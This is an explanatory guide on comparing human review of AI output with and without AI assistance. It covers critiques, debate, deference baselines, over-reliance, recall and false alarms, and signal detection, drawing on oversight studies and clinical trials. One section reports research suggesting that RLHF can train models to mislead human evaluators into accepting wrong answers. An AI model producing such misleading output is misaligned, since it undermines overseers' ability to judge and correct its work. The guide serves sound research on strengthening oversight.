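# How to compare human oversight of AI with and without AI assistance: measures, study designs and statistics

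## What is being compared, and the basic terms

In human oversight of AI, people check what an AI system has produced and accept, correct or reject it. For example, a programmer reads model-written code before it goes into a product, or a fact-checker looks up the claims in a chatbot's answer. Checkers now often have AI help, such as a list of suspected faults, search results or a recommended verdict. This help may improve the checking, but it may also slow people down, lead them to look for faults that do not exist, or cause them to drop a correct verdict. Researchers test its effect with experiments that compare checking with and without it.

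### Why people check AI output, and why it gets harder

A verdict on AI output can decide what happens to one piece of work or, in training, shape the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated highly. When raters overlook a fault, the model is rewarded as if the work were sound, so McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, treat people's ability to judge output as a fundamental limit on RLHF. Human oversight is also a legal requirement for some systems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the people overseeing high-risk systems to be able to understand what those systems can and cannot do, though it leaves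 the depth of understanding vague.

The most obvious difficulty is the volume of work to review. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of review and 22% found it easier. Oversized changes had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%, and 47% more often reviewed code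 less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% did so less often. In open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026 human reviewers were writing about a third as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had written per thousand lines of any code in early 2024. Comment counts are a rough proxy for attention, but they are consistent with the survey.

Errors may also get harder to see. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which discusses AI systems that do safety research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers do not look for them. For example, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that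 it is being tested. And some correct-looking work may rest on arguments that no human can follow. These reasons are predictions, but there is earlier measured evidence in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, where Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, although the same models were also better at criticising them.

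The widely cited experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) should carry less weight than it often does. People judged a model's answers to questions about long stories, before and after the model was trained with RLHF. The answers did not get better, yet the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 47% to 70%. A later re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of this to faults in the training set-up. The stories had been cut so short that the model lacked the information to answer in some 86–88% of cases, and the reward model, which scored the answers during training, was not given the story at all. With both faults repaired and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The 23-point rise is therefore not a sound estimate of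 what ordinary training does. However, the critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that training on approval can in principle reward misleading answers.

Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. Bodkin and colleagues recount that the term has had two meanings: making good use of limited human attention, and supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. AI assistance is a proposed way to do both.

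### What assistance can consist of

The simplest form of AI assistance is a *critique*, a written note of what seems wrong with a piece of work. Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of summaries and gave them to paid labellers, who then found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. This approach assumes that confirming a fault someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. A critic can also invent faults, and a reviewer who believes them will reject sound work.

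Assistance can instead supply *evidence* and leave the judging to the person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a fact-checking assistant that could separately show its search results, quotations selected from them, its reasoning about each claim, its verdict, and its confidence in that verdict. They showed different groups of people different combinations of these parts. Comparing the groups can reveal which parts produce an effect, which is impossible in a study that tests "AI assistance" as a single package. A *recommended verdict* is at the opposite extreme from bare search results, since a reviewer can simply copy it.

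In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the judge as assessing the arguments rather than the underlying task. Much depends on whether the judge can also see the reference material, such as the story that a question is about. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the favourable findings on debate come from studies that withheld this material from the judge. Reviewers at work can usually consult it.

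Practice is messier, because developers who use AI in different ways would all say that they review with AI assistance. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked about their own use of AI in review, 79% used it to understand a change and guide their reading, 46% had it write comments and posted some of them, and 23% let it post comments they had not read.

### What makes something a protocol

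An *oversight protocol* is a fixed procedure that people follow, with or without AI help, to judge the output of an AI system. It must be described fully enough for someone else to repeat it. The description must specify who the *reviewers* are (the people who inspect the work and give a verdict), what they see, in what order and for how long, and how their verdicts are combined into one. Each piece of work they judge is a *case*.

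Despite the trouble with its training runs, the study by Wen and colleagues gives an example of such a description. They recruited ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience, to judge programs. Each student saw a problem and a program, could run the program and write tests for it, and had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students gave their confidence in five steps from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. No student saw the same problem twice or knew which version of the model had written the program. The contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about fifty minutes a case. Both groups checked code without AI help, but a result from one is weak evidence about the other.

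The timing of AI advice matters because reviewers who see it early may make up their minds before looking for themselves. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to commit to a decision before seeing it.

The rule for combining verdicts can change the result as much as the assistance does. In the same fact-checking study, individual reviewers without assistance judged 75.1% of sentences correctly. Combining the same verdicts by majority vote on each sentence, with a tie counting as "inaccurate", raised the figure to 80.6%.

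A protocol also has to say which cases reach a person at all. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, makes the point that competent reviewers are of limited use if the wrong outputs get to them. Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, 280 out of 1,918, and let the AI's verdict stand on the rest. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) sets out a different rule:

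1. An AI system answers a question or abstains.
2. A second AI system, the auditor, flags the answer if it seems wrong.
3. Every flagged answer goes to a judge, who may be a person. So does a random share of the unflagged ones, and neither AI system can tell in advance which.

If the auditor flags 10 answers in 100 and the random share is one in ten, the judge sees about 19 answers, which are the 10 flagged ones and about 9 of the other 90. Without the random share, the judge would never see any errors the auditor missed.

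Each condition in an experiment, such as assisted, unassisted, or AI alone, is called an *arm*. The cleanest comparisons change only one element of the protocol between arms. If assisted reviewers also get twice as much time, nobody can tell whether a difference in results came from the assistance or the extra time.

### A constructed example

The following case and its numbers are invented so that the same figures can illustrate every measure and design.

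Ten reviewers judge 120 code changes written by an AI system. Sixty of the changes contain one *planted error* each, a bug the organisers put in on purpose, and the other 60 are sound. The organisers therefore know the right verdict for every change, called its *reference label*. Reviewers work either unassisted or with an AI critique beside the code. The table turns the rates into counts for one average reviewer judging all 120 changes in one arm.

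| Constructed example | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs caught, out of 60 | 30 (50%) | 39 (65%) |
| Sound changes wrongly flagged, out of 60 | 6 (10%) | 12 (20%) |
| Time per change | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time for all 120 changes | 20 hours | 24 hours |

The unassisted figures are plausible. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with planted errors among the correct ones. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments.

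With assistance, nine more bugs were caught, but there were six more false alarms and the work took four more hours. Someone who fears a security hole will judge whether that is worthwhile differently from someone whose programmers already spend their days answering mistaken objections. The table also doesn't show how the critic would have done with no human involved. But we first need to know whether the difference between the columns would appear again if the organisers repeated the study.

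### The statistics the comparison needs

*Random assignment* means that chance decides which reviewers, or which cases, get the assistance. If reviewers choose for themselves, the effect of the assistance is hard to separate from their reasons for choosing it. Newman and colleagues found that developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not. The tools may have added work, but the interviews suggest that developers turned to them because their workloads were heavy. Random assignment spreads overworked reviewers evenly across both arms, apart from chance differences. The arms should also run at the same time. Jain and colleagues reran their unassisted arm alongside the assisted ones, in case performance had shifted since their earlier round.

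The difference a study observes is its *estimate* of the true effect. In the constructed example, the estimate for bugs caught is 15 percentage points. Another set of changes would have given a somewhat different estimate, and the *standard error* measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one set to the next. In the smallest version of the example, one unassisted reviewer and one assisted reviewer each judge a different set of 60 buggy changes. The standard error of a proportion *p* among *n* independent cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 6.5 points for the 50% catch rate and 6.2 points for the 65% rate. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two standard errors, or 8.9 points.

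A *95% confidence interval* extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Over many repetitions of a study, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value. Here the interval runs from −2.5 to 32.5 points, so the data are consistent with a large benefit or with none. Error bars in published charts don't always show this interval. Those in Saunders and colleagues show one standard error either side, which is about a 68% interval, while those in Jain and colleagues show 95% intervals. One-standard-error bars are about half as long for the same uncertainty.

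The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistance made no difference. In the small example it is about 0.1. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. For example, Jain and colleagues report that search results and quoted evidence raised reviewers' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, with a p-value of 0.023. The p-value does not measure the size of the effect, so even a small effect can have a small p-value. A study with too little data can also produce a large p-value when the assistance does help.

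The comparison so far is *unpaired*, meaning that the two arms judged different changes, and one set may have been easier. In a *paired* comparison, both arms judge the same changes, and the analysis uses the difference on each. Suppose that both reviewers catch 27 of the same 60 bugs, both miss 18, the assisted reviewer alone catches 12 and the unassisted reviewer alone catches 3. The totals are still 39 and 30, but the 45 bugs on which the two agree no longer add noise, and the standard error falls from 8.9 points to 6.2. The interval now runs from about 3 to 27 points, and the p-value drops to about 0.035. Pairing also helps when people score written reviews, because, as McAleese and colleagues note, ratings are more consistent within a side-by-side comparison than across separate ones.

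Pairing by case does not control for differences between reviewers. With one reviewer in each arm, the whole 15-point difference could come from the assisted reviewer being the better programmer, and neither standard error above accounts for that.

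## Which comparison answers the question: unassisted reviewers, AI alone, or simple deference

The claim that AI assistance helps reviewers can mean that assisted reviewers do better than unassisted reviewers, better than the AI alone, or better than people who follow the simple rule of keeping their own verdict when they are sure of it and otherwise accepting the AI's answer. One study can support the first claim and contradict the other two, and most studies test only the first.

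### Three differences between arms

Each claim is a difference between two accuracies on the same cases:

- assisted reviewers minus unassisted reviewers, which is the effect of the assistance
- assisted reviewers minus the AI alone, which is what the reviewers add to the AI
- assisted reviewers minus the deference rule, which is what they add beyond their own prior knowledge

Suppose reviewers are sure of their verdict on a share *s* of the cases and right on a fraction *h* of those, and the AI is right on a fraction *a* of the rest. The rule's accuracy is then *sh* + (1 − *s*)*a*.

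In the constructed example, reviewers give 84 correct verdicts out of 120 without assistance (30 bugs caught and 54 sound changes passed) and 87 with it (39 bugs caught and 48 sound changes passed). Suppose the critic alone is right on 90 of the 120 changes. Suppose also that unassisted reviewers are sure about 40 changes and right on 38 of them, and that the critic is right on 56 of the other 80.

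| Constructed example | Correct verdicts out of 120 | Accuracy | Assisted reviewers minus this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reviewers | 84 | 70.0% | +2.5 points |
| AI alone | 90 | 75.0% | −2.5 points |
| Deference rule | 94 | 78.3% | −5.8 points |
| Assisted reviewers | 87 | 72.5% | |

Researchers can score the deference rule without recruiting anyone else, using the unassisted reviewers' verdicts and stated confidence, and the AI's answers on the same cases. They should set the confidence level that counts as "sure" before seeing the results, because choosing the best cut-off afterwards would overstate the rule's performance.

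*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines *augmentation* as a person with AI doing better than the person alone, and *synergy*, which other researchers call *complementarity*, as the two together doing better than either alone. Augmentation is the relevant test where law or safety requires a person to decide. Where the AI could do the job alone, a reviewer is worth having only if they improve on its results.

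A reviewer who follows the deference rule never examines the AI's answer, so a protocol that only performs as well as the rule gives no evidence that reviewers can tell good AI output from bad. The rule works well while people have knowledge that the AI lacks, but its advantage over the AI alone shrinks towards zero as the AI's knowledge grows.

### Trials with physicians

Some of the clearest comparisons come from medicine, although the physicians in these trials made decisions with an AI's help rather than checking its finished work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference works and search engines, and had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know which group an answer came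 from scored the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, an estimated 16 points higher than physicians without it (interval 2 to 30).

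All 22 physicians whose transcripts were available had used the tool. But they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt for the AI-alone arm over several attempts. The 92% therefore shows what GPT-4 could do with a refined prompt, and it comes from only three runs through the six cases.

The same group's second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), had a different result. In it, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in cases with no single right answer, such as a lung nodule found by chance. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an estimated difference of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2), but those with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The trial thus found augmentation but no sign that physicians with GPT-4 did better than GPT-4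 alone, though the interval for that second difference is wide, from −9 to 7 points. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because graders gave credit for every reasonable point and took nothing off for wrong ones. A code reviewer scored this way could do well by listing every conceivable fault.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tried to close the gap by redesigning the collaboration. A customised GPT-4 assessed each case, compared its assessment with the physician's and commented on where they disagreed. The 70 physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they answered first, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results and 90% according to its abstract, and neither workflow's score differed significantly from the AI's. The trial had no separate unassisted arm, and the 75% came from the first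 answers of physicians who then saw the AI's opinion and could revise.

A more recent trial gives a reason to distrust first answers as a baseline. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 physicians, most of them kidney specialists. Physicians in the assisted arm answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could change their answers. Their final top three diagnoses included the right one 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the unassisted arm and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Assisted physicians were therefore about 20 percentage points more accurate than unassisted ones but still about 20 points less accurate than the AI alone.

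Before they saw the suggestions, however, the assisted physicians were right only 25.4% of the time, 12 points below the unassisted arm. Some of this may be chance, but people who know that help is coming may also put less effort into a first attempt. Using first answers as the baseline would have made the gain look like 32 points. The unassisted physicians also had no reference works, unlike those in the trials by Goh and colleagues, which may help explain why the gain was so much larger than in those trials.

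Trials with real patients can usually compare assisted clinicians only with unassisted ones. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without a language model's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted arm and 2.0% in the unassisted arm. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with assistance, but the interval, from 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, which would mean no effect. The trial had no AI-alone arm, which would have meant leaving patients' care to the software.

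### Whether deference can explain the gains

In one early study of scalable oversight, people with AI assistance did better than the AI alone and better than they did unassisted. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people a chat assistant and difficult four-option questions. Some came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, where participants had only five minutes.

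| Accuracy in the study by Bowman and colleagues | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The table also shows that the "AI alone" score depends on how the model is prompted. Better prompting added about eight points on each task. If a researcher had reported only the score from the direct question, the people's contribution would have looked nearly twice as large.

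The human results come from four people per task. The researchers had removed a fifth person from each group because those two people scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the AI's best. They wanted participants who lacked knowledge that the AI could supply, but they acknowledge that removing the strongest people makes it harder to see assistance fail. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which reviewers of real AI output seldom do. This probably mattered little, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

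*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for the MMLU result, that participants answered what they knew and took the assistant's word for the rest. In the transcripts, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. A second dataset from the same team showed the same pattern. If careful cross-examination had produced the gains, longer conversations should have led to correct answers more often. The evidence is indirect, because hard questions also lead to longer conversations.

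A rough calculation shows that deference could have been enough. If participants either knew an answer or guessed among the four options, an accuracy of 57.2% means that they knew about 43% of the answers. If the assistant was right on 57.2% of the others, as it was overall, the deference rule gives 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, close to the 75.4% that participants scored. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, clearly below the 76.8% that participants reached. Participants in that task often asked the assistant for a quotation and looked it up in the story, so some of them were checking its answers. Recchia and colleagues found no link in that task between the length of a conversation and its success.

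Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants could not rely much on their own knowledge. They asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They first answered alone, then questioned the model as they wished and answered again.

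With assistance, accuracy rose from 55% to 71% (interval 68% to 74%). Accepting every answer the model originally gave would have scored 75%, a statistically significant difference. By the same rough calculation as before, participants knew about 10% of the answers, and the deference rule would have scored between 77% and 78%. Assisted participants therefore scored 16 points higher than unassisted people, but lower than both the model alone and the deference rule.

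Their second study gave people more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For every question, they read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, so neither group did better than the AI alone. Among the first 67 participants, the list lowered accuracy slightly. That difference disappeared in a second wave, which paid $15 per correct answer and had somewhat different instructions. The list may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its points were likely to help.

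Searching made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Another ten people searched the web without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so this is weak evidence, but it leaves open whether GPT-4's answer added anything to an ordinary search.

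### What meta-analyses find

In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used *Hedges' g*, the difference between two arms' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

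Combining people with AI beat either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the collection found both patterns using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain both results, but they did not test this.

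The average is a poor predictor of how any particular protocol will perform. Almost all of the variation among the results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, and the factors examined explained only part of it. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance. Recchia and colleagues also note that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. In a small study, the better of the two arms scores higher partly by chance, so comparing the combination with it makes synergy look somewhat worse than it is.

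An update covering generative AI reached a similar result with almost entirely different studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the literature, and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 results, about 9%, came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. The agents may also have misread papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

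These averages could be too pessimistic because of how researchers usually run such experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants whether their answers were right. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy in studies that gave this feedback (*g* = 0.30) and with negative synergy in those that did not (*g* = −0.31). The first estimate is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and no study had varied feedback experimentally. Even if feedback helps, it may not help much with oversight, where often nobody knows the right answer.

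### Over-reliance and under-reliance

An average can hide two opposite faults. *Over-reliance* means following AI advice that is wrong where the reviewer alone would have been right. *Under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice where the reviewer alone would have been wrong. To measure them, researchers record each verdict before and after the advice and separate the cases by whether the AI was right:

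- The over-reliance rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer ends up wrong, among those where the reviewer was right at first and the AI was wrong.
- The under-reliance rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer stays wrong, among those where the reviewer was wrong at first and the AI was right.

In the kidney trial, Bentegeac and colleagues counted 178 initially wrong answers for which GPT-5's suggestion was right. Physicians corrected 85 of them and left 93 wrong, an under-reliance rate of 52%. The paper also reports that only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But 69 is about the number of initially correct answers in the whole arm, so it seems to include many cases in which GPT-5 was also right and there was no bad advice to follow. If GPT-5 erred on those 69 as often as it did overall, about 16 of the suggestions were wrong, and the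 over-reliance rate was nearer 6% than 1.5%. Even so, far more of the physicians' final errors came from rejecting correct suggestions (93) than from accepting wrong ones (1).

If reviewers give no verdict before seeing the AI's advice, the unassisted arm can serve as the baseline instead. The net harm of wrong advice is then how much less accurate the assisted arm is than the unassisted arm on the cases the AI got wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment of this kind in which ten breast-screening readers had a median detection rate, on cancers the AI had missed, of 71% unassisted and 39% with the AI.

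Another mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews found a larger effect, but it is harder to interpret. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Because the experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, the effect combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

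In the experiment with GPT-3.5, each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong beforehand, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. Since overall accuracy was 71%, participants must have been right on about 82% of the other questions. They had some ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. On average, their confidence shifted towards the model's original answer by enough to take someone from 50% to 82% when that answer was right, but only to 69% when it was wrong.

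Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer and supported it throughout. In 40, participants had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the answer from the model's responses. Looking for contradictions would not work on an AI whose mistakes were consistent.

Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. In an unplanned analysis, this raised their accuracy on the questions that the model had got wrong. Overall they scored 73%, against 69% for the others, which was not a significant improvement in the planned test. Their *Brier score*, which measures error in stated probabilities (lower is better), was worse, at 0.376 against 0.329. The participants who saw no arguments trusted the model more, and this improved their score because the model was right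 three times out of four. With a less accurate model, the same trust might have lowered their score.

### An adviser wrong half the time and one wrong at its natural rate

The value of making reviewers more sceptical thus depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right on a fraction *q* of cases, and reviewers are right on a fraction *r* of those and a fraction *w* of the rest, the reviewers' overall accuracy is *qr* + (1 − *q*)*w*. The table applies this formula to the GPT-3.5 experiment (*r* = 82%, *w* = 37.5%) and to an invented protocol that makes reviewers more sceptical (*r* = 74%, *w* = 55%).

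| How often the AI is right | Accuracy at the rates in the GPT-3.5 experiment | Accuracy with the more sceptical protocol | Accuracy from always accepting the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 64.5% | 50% |
| 75% | 71% | 69% | 75% |
| 90% | 78% | 72% | 90% |

The sceptical protocol does better than the other protocol when the AI is wrong half the time, and worse when the AI is wrong less often. When the AI is right 75% or 90% of the time, both protocols do worse than simply accepting everything it says.

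Many experiments on debate compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers have assigned to it, and that answer is correct half the time. This design produces equal amounts of data on right and wrong advice, and it tests whether people can resist a persuasive argument for a false answer. It cannot show whether they would do better by deferring to the AI, because always deferring would make them right only half the time. It can also make capable AI look worse as an adviser. Recchia and colleagues cite a study by Khan and colleagues in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate. Judges agreed with the stronger consultants more often, but the design kept those consultants right only half the time.

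In *open consultancy* the AI argues for the answer it chooses, so it argues for a wrong answer only as often as it would normally give one. This is closer to how people would use the AI, and it makes simple deference a strong baseline. According to Recchia and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found no consistent overall advantage for debate over open consultancy when weak AI models acted as judges, although debate did better when the advising model was wrong. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model.

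If a study keeps the AI's natural error rate, an adviser that is right 95% of the time gives wrong advice on only five cases in a hundred, too few to measure over-reliance well. Researchers can add cases that the AI is known to get wrong and use the formula to reweight the results, but this assumes that reviewers trust the AI equally at both error rates, which may not be true if they notice how often it fails. In the experiment with 27 radiologists, 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than for systems in clinical use. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists can be misled, but not how often this would happen in routine screening.

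## Errors caught and false alarms

Accuracy gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, so it can hide what assistance does. In the constructed example, accuracy rises by only 2.5 points with the critique, because extra false alarms cancel most of the gain from catching more bugs. Scoring missed errors and false alarms separately shows both changes.

### Recall, false alarm rate and precision

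*Recall* is the share of real errors that the reviewer catches, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that the reviewer wrongly flags. *Precision* is the share of the reviewer's flags that are right. In the constructed example, recall rises from 50% to 65% with assistance, the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 20%, and precision falls from 83% (30 of 36 flags) to 76% (39 of 51).

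Measuring recall alone rewards reviewers for flagging everything. A reviewer who rejected all 120 changes unread would have perfect recall, a false alarm rate of 100% and a precision of 50%. Precision alone can reward flagging too little, because it doesn't count the faults a reviewer misses. Kwon (2026) points out in *We Fixed the Scorer First* that an AI code reviewer gets higher precision simply by discarding more of its findings, even when some of those are real faults.

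Precision also depends on how common errors are. If only 5% of changes had bugs and the other rates stayed the same, 2,000 changes would include 100 bugs. Unassisted reviewers would catch 50 of them and raise 190 false alarms, for a precision of 21%. Assisted reviewers would catch 65 and raise 380 false alarms, for a precision of 15%. For rare events, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, therefore recommends reporting how many alerts a system raises and how much manual checking they cause.

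When reviewers write comments instead of giving a verdict, the false alarm rate has no clear denominator, because nobody can count the places where they might have objected wrongly. Researchers can still measure precision, but someone has to check every comment. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists did this for AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One said that checking the code would take too long to do routinely, and at least one used an AI coding tool to verify an AI reviewer's claims. Recording whether developers act on comments takes less work but is less informative. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier work in which 60–70% of AI-written review comments stayed unresolved, but a correct comment may also go unresolved because the developer is busy.

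### What a benchmark loses without false alarms

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, while the worst caught 30 and made 125. Together, the systems caught 93 errors. Ranking the systems by how much they wrote gives the same order as ranking them by errors caught, except that the top two swap places.

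The leaders may be better at finding errors, or they may just object to more things. We cannot tell which from the benchmark, because nobody checked whether the other comments were right. Some probably were, since the original papers had flaws too. Litvak acknowledges that the test measures recall but not precision.

Including sound cases in a test shows how often reviewers raise false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested AI reviewers of scientific code on planted defects and 69 sound changes. Of the 47 defects that reached the review stage, the models caught between 31 and 46. The model that caught 46 also wrongly rejected 40 of the sound changes, more than any other. The researchers chose it anyway, because a false rejection only used up one of the system's five attempts and required another review.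 They might have chosen differently if human programmers had to answer the objections.

### Telling better discrimination from readier flagging

*Signal detection theory* separates how well reviewers tell faulty cases from sound ones from how readily they flag. In its basic form, every case arouses some amount of suspicion, and the reviewer flags it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Suspicion follows a normal distribution among sound cases and another, centred higher, among faulty ones. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity*, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

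d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(*p*) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share *p* of the values below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The position of the threshold is the *criterion*, *c*:

*c* = −½ [z(recall) + z(false alarm rate)]

A criterion of zero means that reviewers miss faulty cases as often as they wrongly flag sound ones. A higher value means that they need more evidence before flagging. (Medical studies also use "sensitivity" as another word for recall, which is a different quantity from d′.)

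In the constructed example, unassisted reviewers have a d′ of 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 and a criterion of 0.64. Assisted reviewers have a d′ of 0.39 − (−0.84) = 1.23 and a criterion of 0.23. The 15-point gain in recall therefore comes from flagging changes more readily, not from better telling buggy changes from sound ones. According to the model, if unassisted reviewers were asked to be more suspicious and lowered their threshold until they wrongly flagged 20% of sound changes, they would catch 67% of the bugs, slightly more than they catch with the critique.

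A small experiment on chest X-rays had a similar result. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 images with and without boxes around suspected tumours. The boxes marked 80% of the real tumours and appeared on 20% of the healthy images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

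| Without boxes → with boxes | Recall | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 67.5% → 80.8% | 5.0% → 23.3% | 2.10 → 1.60 | 0.60 → −0.07 |
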